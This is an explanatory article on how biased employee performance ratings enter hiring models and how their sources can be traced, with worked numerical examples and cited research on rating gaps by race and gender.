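# Biased employee evaluations in hiring models: repairing the measurement or matching group distributions

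## How employee evaluations enter hiring models

A hiring model is a statistical program that scores job applicants using information such as résumés, questionnaire answers or recorded interviews. Employers use the scores to decide whom to interview or hire. To build such a model, a developer needs examples of people whose work has already turned out well or badly. The record employers often have on hand is the performance rating a manager gives an employee at a review.

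If managers give members of one group lower ratings for equally good work, a model built on those ratings can carry the error over to applicants. One common remedy rescales the scores until the groups' distributions match. Its simplest form, group norming, compares each person only with members of their own group. Another remedy is to find and correct the fault in how managers produce ratings. Choosing between them requires some knowledge of how a model uses ratings and what ratings reflect besides the quality of someone's work.

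### Target, feature and criterion

Ratings enter hiring models by three routes. The most direct is as the target variable, or label, which is the recorded outcome a developer trains a model to predict. The developer trains the model to predict current employees' ratings from other information about them, then runs it on applicants. *The Fragility of Fairness* (2024) describes a company that receives thousands of applications for every job and scores applicants by the reviews a model predicts from their résumés. This choice is understandable, since companies already have reviews but no direct measure of employee quality. But the model's accuracy is measured against those same reviews, so a model that reproduced every prejudice in them would be rated more accurate than one that left the prejudices out.

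Ratings can shape what a hiring model is trained to predict without appearing in the data. In *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring*, Bommasani, Bana and colleagues (2026) studied the vendor pymetrics, which has applicants play online games and trains a classifier for each client. The positive examples are the game results of at least 50 current employees in the role, and the negative examples are random profiles from the vendor's database. The employer influences the model mainly by choosing these employees, who are top performers according to *What does it mean to solve the problem of discrimination in hiring?* (2019). If the employer uses performance reviews to choose them, the reviews enter the model as a yes-or-no label.

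Evaluations can also serve as features, the information about a person that a model takes as input. When employees apply for an internal move or former employees apply to return, a model can use their past ratings. Fabris, Baranowska and colleagues (2025) note in *Fairness and Bias in Algorithmic Hiring* that software can already automate part of promotion and succession planning, and that staff evaluations generate data that influence later rounds of hiring. An invented IBM personnel dataset that appears in *Designing for Ethical AI* (2026) illustrates such files, with a Performance Rating field alongside education and job satisfaction, although analysts use it to explore who quits, not whom to hire.

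References and interview scores are employee evaluations too, since each is one person's judgment of another. Campion (2025), in *Can Legal and Professional Personnel Selection Principles be Met With Machine Learning*, counts reference letters among the narrative material that employers collect but often don't score, and that machines could now score. Interview scores deserve the same suspicion as reviews. Developers train automated interview scorers on human ratings of video interviews. Leong, Roohr and colleagues (2019), in *To Trust, or Not to Trust?*, examined ratings of this kind and found preliminary evidence of biases, most of them visual.

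The remaining use of ratings is to show that a finished tool works. Personnel psychologists do this by correlating the tool's scores with a measure of job performance, which they call the criterion. The criterion is usually supervisors' ratings. *Meta-Analysis of Interrater Reliability of Supervisory Performance Ratings* describes job performance ratings as the most widely used criteria in work psychology. *Meta-Analysis of the Validity of General Mental Ability for Five Performance Criteria* also examines production data, work-sample tests, grades and instructors' ratings. In the machine-learning studies that Campion reviews, researchers checked assessment scores against supervisors' ratings of managers and technical professionals, and interview scores against supervisors' ratings of call-centre and maintenance staff. The correlations were about 0.20 before statistical correction and 0.40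 after, much like those for tests of mental ability.

Supervisors' ratings matter even for hiring tools that were not trained on them, because they are also the criterion for judging whether a tool is valid. This applies even to a test that a psychologist writes by hand, without machine learning. If the ratings have the same bias as the tool, validation will not reveal it. *The Fragility of Fairness* likewise points out that a classifier can appear to satisfy a fairness metric when the metric has merely inherited the bias of the outcome.

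### How common these uses are

Firm numbers on how often hiring models use employee ratings are scarce. Bommasani and colleagues report that over 90% of US employers screen or rank applicants with algorithms, and Fabris and colleagues cite a count of more than 250 AI tools for human resources, but neither figure is specific to ratings. The closest thing to a census of the outcomes that hiring models predict is *Mitigating Bias in Algorithmic Hiring* (Raghavan, Barocas and colleagues, 2019), which searched the websites of just under twenty vendors of algorithmic assessments in April 2019. Fifteen offered customizable assessments, and eight of these built them from data on the client's past and current employees. Vendors generally let the client choose the outcome, such as performance reviews, sales numbers or retention. They did not disclose on their websites how many clients chose reviews.

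Newer work shows more clearly how widely hiring models are used than what they are trained to predict. The pymetrics records that Bommasani and colleagues obtained run from December 2018 to December 2022 and cover 156 employers, 1,746 positions and about 4.2 million applications, so models trained on an employer's hand-picked staff were used in real hiring on a large scale. Simpson and Sloane (2025), in *The Talent Acquisition and Recruiting AI (TARAI) Index*, map more than 100 recruiting products by what they automate and what their makers claim about them, but they do not report how many were trained on ratings.

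Many hiring models use something other than employee evaluations. *Learning about Markets from Models* (2026) studies three firms on a Mexican hiring platform, including a multinational coffeehouse chain. All three had models trained to predict whether a new hire would leave within 90 days. *Hiring as Exploration* (2024) describes a common approach in which the model predicts whether a recruiter will decide to interview an applicant. That decision is also a human judgement, but of applicants rather than employees. *Decision Traces* (2026) asserts that platforms such as Eightfold AI, Phenom People and HireVue typically analyse résumés or interviews without connecting them to later performance. This is hard to reconcile with the 2019 review, in which HireVue was one of the eight vendors using clients' employee data. Practice may have changed since, or the claim may be too broad. Some newer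 products are built on general-purpose language models, which can score candidates without access to the employer's ratings. Privacy International's *Humanless Resources?* tested two tools that give candidates an AI "match score", and the maker of one said that it now runs on OpenAI's GPT-5.

Campion counts nearly 20 studies of machine learning in selection in the leading journals since 2016, several of which used supervisors' ratings as the criterion. Outside those journals, systems are often not checked against later job performance. Several of the recent systems in *From Matching Models to Recruiting Agents* (2026) came with no evidence about anyone's later work. That review also covers a large experiment with AI voice interviews that did follow people into the job, but it used retention and productivity records rather than ratings. In a comparison of 53,660 applications assigned directly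 to an AI or a human interviewer, the AI interview raised the offer rate by 12% and one-month retention by 18%, with no significant difference in productivity among the workers whose output was on record. Ratings seem to be a standard measure in validation research. They also seem to be an established option as a target for hiring models, though how often they are used that way is unknown.

### What a rating contains

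How well a person does the job is what social scientists call a construct: a quality that one wants to know and cannot observe directly. What the company has is a number at the end of a measurement process, meaning everything that turns work into a recorded rating, from the tasks a person gets to the manager, the form, the meetings and the records. One line relates the number to the construct:

recorded rating = true performance + systematic error + noise

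Noise is error that varies from rating to rating without favouring a group, such as the effect of a manager's mood that day. Averaging more ratings does not remove systematic error. *Measurement and Fairness* (Jacobs and Wallach, 2021) illustrates the difference with people's heights. Repeated ruler measurements of one person have small errors that scatter around zero, so their average approaches the true height. On dating websites, men and women both overstate their heights, but men do so more often and by more. Averaging does not remove this error, because it correlates with gender.

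Some systematic error is harmless for hiring. If every manager in a firm adds half a point to everybody's mark, the order of the employees stays the same. Rating bias, as the term applies here, is the harmful kind: systematic error that makes equally good workers from different groups receive different ratings. It need not come from open hostility. *Designing Fair AI for Managing Employees in Organizations* (2020) points out that an evaluation score is likely to reflect the employee's relationship with the manager, and support from co-workers and the organisation, as well as the work. (These do not all belong in the same term of the equation. Support from colleagues may improve the work itself, while a friendship with the manager may improve only the mark.)

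Two further terms describe the quality of a rating. Reliability is how far repeated or independent ratings of the same work agree, and validity is how far a rating reflects the construct. Noise lowers reliability. Bias need not, because two managers with the same prejudice will agree with each other very well. Write the rating as R = T + b + e, where T is true performance, b the systematic error and e the noise. If two raters share the same b, what they agree on is T + b, and the reliability of their ratings is

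reliability = Var(T + b) / Var(R)

where Var is the variance, the usual measure of spread. A high value means that there is little noise. It leaves open how much of the agreement is about the work.

Poor reliability can be detected from the scores alone. Jacobs and Wallach recall a New York City teacher with more than 26 years' experience whose score, from a model based on pupils' test results, rose from 6 to 96 out of 100 in a year. Poor validity is harder to detect because the scores can be stable and plausible. Their example is a model that US health programmes used to find the patients with the greatest need of care. It predicted the cost of care instead, and Black patients cost less than white patients with comparable needs because they had less access to care. Only 18% of the patients it selected were Black. Researchers discovered the fault by comparing the predictions with separate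 records of how ill the patients were.

An employer rarely has a separate record of an employee's true performance. Raghavan and colleagues doubt that anyone can define an objective measure of a good employee, let alone collect data on one. An employer could replace a salesperson's reviews with the number of sales closed, but that number depends partly on customers, who may be prejudiced, and on which customers the manager assigned. Length of service depends partly on how the company treats people. Fabris and colleagues observe that groups who face more discrimination and harassment at work may stay for a shorter time, and that a model trained to maximise tenure can then penalise them. Each substitute has its own systematic error and noise. An employer can still learn more from several imperfect records than from one, provided that their errors do not all run in the same direction.

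### Why a gap in ratings has no single explanation

In a textbook example from research on fairness in machine learning, a hiring committee knows each applicant's college grade average and interview score. For people it hired in the past, it has the same information and their average performance review after two years. The committee fits a linear regression, which weights the two inputs to predict the review as closely as possible, and hires the applicants whose predicted review exceeds a cutoff. The applicants fall into two groups, which the textbook draws as triangles and squares. The regression does not use group membership, but the committee still selects triangles more often, because squares hired in the past had lower reviews and the inputs, particularly grades, correlate with the group. Leaving grades out would weaken that correlation but make the predictions worse.

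The squares' lower reviews may have had one or more of several causes. Their managers may have discriminated when they filled in the forms. The workplace may have been less welcoming to squares and kept them from working at their best. The gap may also come from the schools the two groups attended, or from some inherent difference between them. In the rating equation, only the managers' discrimination in the reviews is systematic error. The other causes affect true performance. If the cause was an unwelcoming workplace, the reviews would be correct, but the employer would still be at fault.

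The reviews themselves cannot settle the matter, and a little algebra shows why. Take the average of each group's ratings. The noise averages out, which leaves

gap in average ratings = gap in true performance + gap in systematic error

The committee knows the gap in average ratings, but not how much of it comes from performance and how much from bias. If triangles average half a point more than squares, they may perform half a point better under fair managers, equally well under managers who take half a point off squares' ratings, or half a point worse under managers who take off a full point. Ten times as many reviews would measure the gap more precisely but would not show how much of it is bias. Campion, who is generally optimistic about machine learning in hiring, argues that a model has no prejudices of its own but will reflect any bias in its training data, and considers distinguishing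 bias from true differences in past hiring data the most urgent problem for research.

Jacobs and Wallach think that many of the harms discussed in the literature on algorithmic fairness arise from a mismatch between a construct and the number that stands in for it, which people overlook because they treat the two as the same thing. They extend the argument to fairness itself, which they consider a construct that people understand in conflicting ways. Researchers have proposed several mathematical definitions of a fair model and argue about which is right. Their dispute is about measurement if they agree on what fairness means and differ only over how to quantify it. But if they mean different things by the word, they disagree about values, and Jacobs and Wallach want them to argue about those openly instead of through formulas.

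Suppose a recruiter believes that the reviews understate the squares' work, and an engineer believes that the reviews are accurate. Both think equally good workers should get equal scores, so evidence about how managers rate people could settle their disagreement. A director wants to hire triangles and squares at equal rates whether or not the reviews are accurate, perhaps because the schools were unequal. The director and the engineer disagree about whether hiring rates should be equal, and no study of managers will resolve that. Yet the recruiter and the director may both ask for a model whose scores have the same distribution in both groups.

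### A worked company

An invented company illustrates both sides of the rating equation. It has two equally sized groups of workers, A and B, who perform equally well. In each group, true performance follows a normal distribution with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. Half of the B workers report to managers who mark B workers down by 1 point. Everyone else is rated accurately. To keep the arithmetic simple, the ratings contain no noise.

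| Workers | Average true performance | Average rating | Share with a rating above 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 0 | 15.9% |
| B, under fair managers | 0 | 0 | 15.9% |
| B, under managers who mark them down | 0 | −1 | 2.3% |
| All of B | 0 | −0.5 | 9.1% |

Bias lowered the ratings of half the B workers by a whole point and left the rest unchanged. This accounts for the entire half-point gap between the groups' average ratings, and it also spreads B's ratings more widely than A's (a standard deviation of about 1.12 instead of 1).

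Suppose the company has 10,000 workers in each group and calls anyone with a rating above 1 a top performer. It finds 1,587 top performers in A. B has just as many, but the company finds only 907 of them: 793 under the fair managers and 114 under the others. If it gives a vendor its list of top performers as examples of good employees, the list will omit about 680 people who belong on it, all from the other managers' teams.

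The company's analysts have only the ratings. They would see the same half-point gap if every manager were fair and B workers performed half a point worse on average. Sorting the ratings by manager would show that B's low marks are concentrated in certain teams, but not whether the managers of those teams rate B workers too harshly or happen to supervise weaker ones. Finding that out requires tests that use other evidence.

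## Tracing how a performance rating is produced

The analysts in the example company know which teams B's low marks come from, but to find out why the marks are low, they have to trace the steps that turn a year of work into a number. Somebody assigned the work, and a manager saw part of it, remembered some of that, wrote it up and chose a point on a scale. A meeting may then have changed the number. The rating reached the vendor's data only if the employee stayed. Error can enter at any of these steps, and its effect on the data depends on which one.

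### Tasks and working conditions

An employee who spent months covering for absent staff may have less to show at the annual review than a colleague who ran a product launch, even if both worked equally well. Such assignments can differ between groups. Benson, Li and Shue (2022), in *"Potential" and the Gender Promotion Gap*, cite research showing that women get more requests to volunteer for service tasks that do not count towards promotion. *Placing Peer Ratings in Context* (Dierdorff and Surface, 2007) analysed peer ratings from 740 participants, covering five aspects of performance in three situations, and found that the ratings depended systematically on the situation as well as on the person's performance. An investigator therefore needs to know who got which clients, shifts and projects, and who decided, as well as the ratings. Some of the resulting difference in ratings will reflect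 a real difference in performance, because a good assignment also teaches the employee something.

Managers can also change how well people work. *Discrimination as a Self-Fulfilling Prophecy* (Glover, Pallais and Pariente, 2017) studied 204 new cashiers in 34 stores of a French grocery chain. About 28% of the cashiers had names of North African or sub-Saharan African origin, which the study used to identify minority workers because French law forbids asking about ethnicity. A computer program set the new cashiers' shifts without their input, so each worked with different managers on different days, and the pairings were close to random. The managers took an implicit association test, which measures how much faster a person sorts words when North African names share a side of the screen with words for bad employees than when French names do. Two thirds of the managers showed moderate to severe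 bias.

Biased managers might simply be bad managers, for everyone. To allow for this, the study compared the change in minority cashiers' work under more biased managers with the change in other cashiers' work:

performance on a given day = β₁ × (minority cashier × manager's bias) + β₂ × (manager's bias) + the cashier's own usual level + features of the shift + error

β₂ is the effect of manager bias on majority cashiers, and β₁ is the additional effect on minority cashiers. For each standard deviation of manager bias, minority cashiers' absence rate rose by 1 percentage point (the average was 1.6%). They stayed 3.3 minutes less on the days they came in, scanned 0.28 fewer items a minute (the average was 18.5) and took 1.2 seconds longer between customers. The time customers took to pay, over which a cashier has little control, did not change. The true effects are probably larger, because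 the bias test is noisy. When people take it twice, their scores correlate at only about 0.56, and Glover and colleagues estimate that this shrinks the measured effects by a factor of about 1.8.

The biased managers do not seem to have been openly hostile. In a later telephone survey, minority cashiers did not report that these managers disliked them, and said that they assigned them cleaning duties less often. But minority cashiers were less likely to remember the biased managers, and cashiers overall worked better under managers they later remembered. Glover and colleagues conclude that biased managers probably interacted less with minority staff. The evidence for this explanation is weaker than the evidence for the effect, because only half of the former cashiers answered the survey. The managers also took the bias test an average of 17 months after the shifts in question, so the study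 cannot fully rule out that earlier experience with minority staff had shaped their scores.

Minority and majority cashiers performed about equally well over all their shifts, so an analyst comparing the two groups' averages would have found nothing to correct. Yet on days with unbiased managers, minority cashiers served an estimated 9% more customers than majority cashiers, and the average minority cashier rose from the 53rd percentile of performance to the 79th. One explanation is that the chain had held minority applicants to a higher hiring standard. An accurate rating of these cashiers' output would contain no systematic error, as the rating equation defines it, but would still understate what they could do under a different manager. To find this effect, analysts need to follow the same people as they move between managers through rotations, transfers or reorganisations.

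### What the manager sees

A store in the French chain had around five managers and 100 to 250 cashiers, so no manager could watch anyone for long. Office managers may see even less of the work and more of its results, and AI has made results harder to interpret. Managers in Singapore struggle to tell whose thinking is behind the work they evaluate and how much of it AI did, according to AsiaOne's *Performance appraisals* (2026), which draws on a survey commissioned by the software company monday.com. Whether this makes ratings wrong depends on what they are meant to measure. If the job includes using AI well, the AI's output is part of the employee's performance. If the employer wants to know what the person can do unaided, two employees with the same output may deserve different ratings.

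Golman and Bhatia (2012), in *Performance Evaluation Inflation and Compression*, worked out what a sensible manager does with incomplete evidence. In their example, employees' competence averages 50 with a standard deviation of 8. A manager called Alice sees a signal of each person's competence, blurred by noise with a standard deviation of 6. Barry's work looks like a 60 and Bob's like a 40. Alice knows that some of the difference is luck, so she moves both estimates towards the average:

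estimate = average + (signal − average) × θ² / (θ² + σ²)

where θ is the spread of competence and σ the spread of the noise. The last fraction is 64/100, so her best estimates are 56.4 for Barry and 43.6 for Bob.

Golman and Bhatia leave demographic bias aside, but it can enter a rating through the formula. Suppose Alice believes, wrongly, that B workers average 10 points less than A workers. She will then use a lower average in the formula for B workers, so if an A worker and a B worker do work that looks identical to her, her estimate for the B worker will be 3.6 points lower. If she sees less of the work and the noise doubles to 12, the difference grows to 6.9 points, because her belief about the group counts for more when she knows less about the person. A manager who talks less with minority staff could therefore harm them in two ways, by lowering their performance and by judging it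 from less evidence. It would help to know how much of each employee's work the manager saw first-hand, and whether that amount differs by group.

### How far supervisors agree

The agreement between two supervisors rating the same employee gives some idea of how much a rating depends on who makes it. Viswesvaran, Ones and Schmidt (1996), in *Comparative analysis of the reliability of job performance ratings*, pooled earlier studies and found an average correlation of 0.52 between supervisors' ratings of overall performance. If ratings follow a bell curve, a second supervisor would put about a third of the first supervisor's top half in the bottom half. Peers agreed with one another less than supervisors did. Raters were more consistent with themselves than with one another, so an employee's ratings may look stable for years only because the manager has stayed the same.

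Scullen, Mount and Goff (2000), in *Understanding the latent structure of job performance ratings*, broke the disagreement into parts. They used two sets of ratings, covering 2,350 and 2,142 managers. Two bosses, two peers, two subordinates and the managers themselves had scored each manager on three aspects of performance. If one boss gave high marks on all three aspects and nobody else did, the surplus could be traced to that boss. Raters' own tendencies accounted for 62% of the variance in one set and 53% in the other. The performance of the person being rated accounted for 21% and 25%, and random error for 11% and 18%. The ratings were meant to help the managers develop, so the figures may not apply exactly to reviews that decide pay.

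Newer estimates are similar, but researchers dispute how to interpret them. In *Uncertainty about Rater Variance and Small Dimension Effects Impact Reliability*, Jackson, Michaelides and colleagues analysed supervisors' ratings of two samples of managers in the United Kingdom (392 and 342 people) and attributed at least 49% of the variance to effects involving the rater. They also discuss an objection the psychologists Murphy and DeShon raised in 2000, that disagreement between supervisors may contain real information. One supervisor may know an employee from meetings with clients and another from logistics work, and the employee may really be better at one than at the other. To estimate roughly how much of the disagreement is information, Jackson and colleagues borrowed a figure from assessment centres, where assessors watch candidates do several exercises. About 34% to 38% of the variance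 in those scores reflected differences that assessors noticed between exercises. Treating the same share of systematic rater variance as real information brought the reliability of supervisors' ratings closer to accepted levels. This is an approximation, because nobody had recorded which situations the supervisors had seen.

Researchers also disagree about whether bosses and peers differ as groups in how they rate. Scullen and colleagues found that a rater's position in the organisation mattered little. Hoffman and colleagues (2010) dispute this in *Rater Source Effects Are Alive and Well After All*. *Rater source factors represent important subcomponents of the criterion construct space* argues that the differences between such groups reflect alternative and perhaps equally valid perspectives on the same person. So when two raters disagree, an investigator should first find out what each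 of them saw.

In Jackson and colleagues' first sample, 17% to 22% of the variance in ratings came from some supervisors being stricter than others with everybody. Another 26% to 34% came from particular supervisors' views of particular employees. The second figure would include the effect of a manager marking down only B workers, but it also includes the effects of friendships, grudges and real insights about individuals. These estimates show that ratings depend heavily on the rater, so group bias is possible, but they don't prove that it exists because they don't compare groups of employees.

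### What goes into the written review

By the time of the annual review, much of the work is months old, and a manager without notes has to rely on memory and a general impression. The quality of managers' written feedback also varies. HR Brew's *Race and gender stereotypes permeate in performance reviews, study finds* (2024) describes an analysis of 23,000 reviews and a survey of 450 workers by Textio, which sells HR software. Managers were inconsistent about who got high-quality feedback that they could act on, and women were the most likely to get low-quality feedback. Differences in wording do not prove that equally good workers got different ratings, because the quality of the work can't be determined from the text. But employees who get useless feedback have less chance to improve, and an investigator has little to check a rating against when the review is vague. For each low rating,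 the investigator can ask which events the manager had in mind and whether anyone wrote them down when they happened.

Language models now do some of this writing. A third of managers use AI for feedback, according to TechRadar's *How would you feel if AI wrote your performance review?*. In Bloomberg Government's *How to Use AI for Annual Job Reviews While Reducing Bias Risks*, employment lawyers warn that if a company's past reviews contain gendered language or harsher scores for one race, an AI system may learn the pattern and repeat it more consistently than a person would. This consistency can also make ratings more reliable without making them more valid. Managers with different prejudices make some different errors when they write their own reviews, but if they all use the same model, their errors become more alike and their ratings agree more.

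Direct evidence about AI-drafted employee reviews is scarce. Textio's *ChatGPT writes performance feedback* describes an early test in which requests for reviews differed only in whether they mentioned "his", "her" or "their" teammates. ChatGPT wrote similar feedback in more than 80% of 150 cases. Models have changed a great deal since then, and a single pronoun is a much weaker cue than a manager's notes on a year of work.

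*Gen-Review* (2025) offers a larger body of evidence from academic peer review, with 81,850 model-written reviews of research papers. The reviews lean strongly towards acceptance. With a neutral prompt, the model gave the score for "slightly below the acceptance threshold" only 35 times. Asking for a positive or negative review moved the scores in that direction. If the same holds for employee evaluations, AI drafts will tend to be generous and will also follow whatever opinion the manager types in. To tell which of these affected a rating, an investigator needs the manager's prompt, the model's draft and the version the manager submitted.

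### Leniency and compression on the rating scale

Next the manager chooses a number. Leniency is the tendency to choose numbers that are too high, and compression is the tendency to choose numbers that are too close together. Golman and Bhatia cite a survey of research in which 60% to 70% of employees were rated in the top two categories of five-point scales. Managers at the drug company Merck in the 1980s put the vast majority of staff in the top five of thirteen categories.

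Golman and Bhatia show that a manager who wants to be accurate can produce both patterns, without cowardice or indifference. Alice's best estimates were already compressed, with Barry and Bob 12.8 points apart although their work looked 20 points apart. If she thinks it six times worse to underrate someone than to overrate them by the same amount, she will choose a rating that she believes has a six-in-seven chance of being high enough. This adds 5.1 points to each rating, so Barry gets 61.5 and Bob gets 48.7. If the noise doubled, she would give them about 60.2 and 54.0, because poorer information makes ratings more generous on average and less informative.

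Leniency would not harm hiring if it were uniform, but in practice it varies. Golman and Bhatia cite findings that it is greater where ratings determine pay, where managers know little about an employee's competence and where manager and employee have a close relationship. Close relationships can produce group bias without any hostility. If Alice worries about underrating people only when she is close to them, only they get the extra 5.1 points, even if their colleagues are equally good. Where managers tend to be closer to workers in group A, that group's ratings rise.

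Differences in managers' strictness can produce a gap between groups even if each manager treats both groups alike. If strict managers take half a point off everyone's rating, and 70% of B workers but only 30% of A workers report to them, B's average will be 0.2 points lower than A's for the same performance. The spread of each manager's ratings and what the ratings are used for are therefore among the first things to look at. When ratings are compressed, so that nearly everyone gets a 4, most of the useful information lies in who gets a 5, and a slight preference at that boundary can decide who counts as a top performer.

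### Ratings of potential

Some rating scales include a forecast by the manager. On the Nine Box grid, which many large firms use to plan promotions, managers rate both past performance and future potential as low, medium or high. Benson and colleagues studied these ratings for 29,809 management-track employees of a North American retail chain between 2011 and 2015. Women were 7.4% more likely than men to have the top rating for performance. They were also 12% more likely to have the lowest rating for potential, and 28% less likely to have the highest. Each year 11.0% of women and 12.6% of men were promoted. Differences in potential ratings accounted for about half of that gap, or a third after adjustment for performance, age, tenure, race and location.

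The potential ratings were informative, since employees with high ones went on to perform better. But women later outperformed men who had started with the same performance and potential ratings, and they were less likely to leave the firm. Managers still gave them lower potential ratings the following year. Later performance was also rated by managers, who might have been too generous to women, but Benson and colleagues give two reasons to doubt this. Among employees with sales data, women also did better than men on recorded sales. And a higher performance rating improved women's chances of promotion about as much as men's, which would be surprising if managers had been inflating women's ratings.

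The summary in Benson, Li and Shue's *Data and Code for “Potential” and the Gender Promotion Gap* (2025) identifies two mechanisms, stereotyping and strategic retention. Managers seem to have given high potential ratings to retain people they were afraid of losing, and men were more likely to quit after the firm passed them over. Such a rating partly measures the risk that the employee will resign. An investigator should check both the criteria on the form and what the manager stands to gain from a high or low rating.

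The study also simulated two remedies. Promoting people without regard to potential ratings or gender nearly closed the promotion gap, but the people promoted had lower predicted performance. Raising the potential ratings of women who had the top performance rating closed the gap and increased predicted performance, so a biased rating can be informative enough to be worth keeping. The authors add that managers who expected such an adjustment might lower women's ratings to cancel it.

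### Calibration meetings and forced distributions

Many companies hold calibration meetings, where managers compare their ratings and adjust them to a common standard. The retail chain held one in each district. The researchers had only the ratings from after the meetings, although the company told them that the meetings rarely changed any. A meeting can correct for one manager's strictness if the other managers have seen the same employees work. If they know an employee only through that manager, they have little basis for correcting the rating. A meeting also won't correct a prejudice that all the managers share. An investigator should ask for the ratings from before and after the meeting, and for the reasons behind each change.

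A forced distribution goes further and fixes the share of employees who may get each rating. This prevents managers from giving everyone a 4, but it also makes each person's rating depend on their teammates, so a good worker in a strong team can get a lower rating than an average worker in a weak one. Its effect on group bias depends on who is in the team. Suppose a manager in the worked company marks B workers down by 1 point and must give the top rating to 20% of the team. In a team of only B workers, the markdown doesn't change anyone's rating, because everyone loses the same point. In a large team that is half A and half B, the top ratings that B workers lose go to A workers, so about 33% of A workers and 7% of B workers get the top rating, compared with 20% of each without bias.

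### Who stays long enough to have a record

A vendor that asks for data on current employees gets no ratings for people who have left. At the French grocery chain, a new cashier could lose the job after more than three absences, and working under biased managers made minority cashiers miss work more often. After six months, the chain offered a longer contract to only 30% to 40% of cashiers, partly on the basis of managers' evaluations. Glover and colleagues had no data on who received the offers, so they could not measure how many minority cashiers missed out on a longer contract because of biased managers.

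The example company shows how departures can hide bias. Suppose it dismisses everyone rated below −1. It loses 15.9% of A workers and the same share of B workers who have fair managers, but half of the B workers whose managers mark them down, including many whose true performance was only slightly below average. The remaining B workers now perform 0.19 better on average than the remaining A workers, yet their average rating is 0.18 lower. Since that rating gap was 0.5 before the dismissals, most of the problem appears to have gone away even though the ratings still put the two groups in the wrong order.

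Departures can also make the other group look better. At the retail chain, men with low performance ratings left more often than women with low ratings, so the men who stayed were more strongly selected for performance, and the comparison, if anything, understated the women's later advantage. An investigator should therefore recover former employees' ratings, along with when and why they left, although applicants the company never hired will have no ratings.

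### Sales figures and other counts

A count such as sales per month still depends on the work an employee is assigned and the conditions they do it in, even though nobody has to remember anything or choose a point on a scale. A machine recorded the cashiers' scanning speed, yet minority cashiers scanned more slowly when a biased manager was on duty. Somebody also has to define the count. The grocery chain timed cashiers from each customer's first item to the last, which left out the time between customers, when biased managers also slowed minority cashiers down. At the retail chain, managers might be judged on whether they met sales targets, and district managers set the performance goals for stores. A store manager with a difficult target can sell more than a colleague and still have a worse record of meeting targets.

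Counts can also distort the work, because employees may neglect whatever isn't counted. A cashier who scans quickly but is rude to customers looks excellent if only scanning speed is measured. That is one reason firms ask for a manager's judgement. A count raises much the same questions as a rating: who assigned the opportunities, who set the target, what the definition leaves out and whose records are missing. The advantage of a count is that it doesn't depend on the manager's memory or choice of number, so its errors are partly different from those in the review.

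### The error each step leaves

A half-point gap in average ratings could come from any of several steps, and the right correction depends on which step produced it. The table shows the main kind of error to expect at each step.

| Point of entry | What can go wrong | What it leaves in the data |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks | One group gets fewer assignments that teach skills | A real performance difference caused by the workplace |
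| Tasks | Some managers give one group less visible work of equal difficulty | A shift under some managers only |
| Working conditions | Biased managers interact less with minority staff | A real performance difference caused by the workplace, under some managers |
| What the manager sees | The manager sees little of anyone's work | More noise, and compressed ratings |
| What the manager sees | Managers share a low expectation of one group and fill gaps with it | A shift for the whole group |
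| Written review | Managers rely on patchy memory | More noise |
| AI-drafted review | One model repeats a pattern from past reviews across the company | A shift for the whole group |
| Rating scale | Managers differ in strictness, or are lenient to people they are close to | A shift under some managers only |
| Rating of potential | Managers share a stereotype about who can lead | A shift for the whole group |
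| Calibration meeting | Nobody else in the room knows the employee's work | Any earlier shift remains |
| Forced distribution | Teams differ in strength | More noise, or a group shift if one group works mainly in strong teams |
| Who stays | Unfairly low ratings drive out good workers | A real performance difference among those who remain, which can hide a shift |
| Sales and other counts | Managers assign unequal customers, territories or targets | A shift under some managers only |

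## Testing whether a rating gap reflects bias

A group's average rating can fall because unequal tasks made its work worse, or because a stereotype lowered its ratings even though its work is as good as anyone's. Telling these cases apart requires evidence from outside the ratings, and every way of bringing in that evidence depends on an assumption that may be wrong.

### One equation with two unknowns

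In the example company, the rating gap of 0.5 is the performance gap plus the gap in systematic error (the error gap), but the analysts know only the total. The table shows what three possible splits would mean for B workers. Each gap is group A's average minus group B's, and performance has a standard deviation of 1 in each group.

| Explanation | Performance gap | Error gap | Rating gap | B workers who outperform the average A worker |
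|---|---|---|---|---|
| No bias | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | 31% |
| Only bias | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 50% |
| Bias that hides a true advantage | −0.5 | 1.0 | 0.5 | 69% |

A rating gap of zero is just as ambiguous, because B workers could be performing better than A workers while biased managers underrate them by the same amount.

Booth, Hickman and colleagues (2021) point out in *Integrating Psychometrics and Computing Perspectives on Bias and Fairness in Affective Computing* that a measure of height is not biased because it shows men to be taller than women on average. Employers can't check performance as directly as height, so they need an indirect way to test whether a rating gap reflects bias. They can give managers identical work to judge, which makes the performance gap zero. They can also estimate the performance gap from another record, such as sales, or keep the workers the same and change who rates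 them.

### How large the gaps are

Researchers usually express a gap as *d*, the difference between two groups' averages divided by the standard deviation of individual scores. In the worked example, the company's half-point gap is a *d* of about 0.47.

McKay and McDaniel (2006), in *A Reexamination of Black–White Mean Differences in Work Performance*, pooled 572 comparisons with a combined sample of about 110,000. Black workers scored 0.27 standard deviations lower than white workers on average, across ratings and other measures of performance. Roth, Huffcutt and Bobko (2003), in *Ethnic group differences in measures of job performance*, had found the same figure for overall ratings. But the gap varied widely across McKay and McDaniel's comparisons. It was 0.17 in journal articles and 0.34 in technical reports, and in five military samples it slightly favoured Black personnel. The 90% interval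 around the average ran from −0.17 to 0.71, and chance differences between samples explained only 23% of the variation. An employer therefore can't use the average to infer the size of its own gap or how much of that gap is bias.

The average gap between men and women is much smaller. Joshi, Son and Roh (2015), in *When can women close the gap?*, found a *d* of 0.04 in men's favour across 93 samples of performance evaluations. The gap in rewards such as salary, bonuses and promotions was 0.56, and the difference in evaluations did not explain it. In Penn State's announcement of the study, Joshi says that employers underrewarded women who performed about as well as men. She is treating the evaluations as roughly accurate. If managers had also marked women down, the difference in rewards would be even harder to justify. An employer that distrusts ratings and trains a hiring model on promotions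 or salaries instead could be choosing a target with a much larger gap.

A pooled gap can also come from where people work. Kordsmeyer, Godehardt and colleagues (2026), in *Gender Differences in Performance and Development Potential and Resulting Impacts on Promotions*, studied 20,199 employees of a wholesale company that operates in more than 30 countries. Men's ratings were higher by a *d* of 0.05 for performance and 0.22 for potential. Neither difference was statistically significant once the analysis allowed for differences in average ratings among 43 subcompanies. An investigator should therefore compare people within the same unit as well as across the company. (The within-unit comparison has its own blind spot, since it leaves out any unfairness in who gets into the generous units.)

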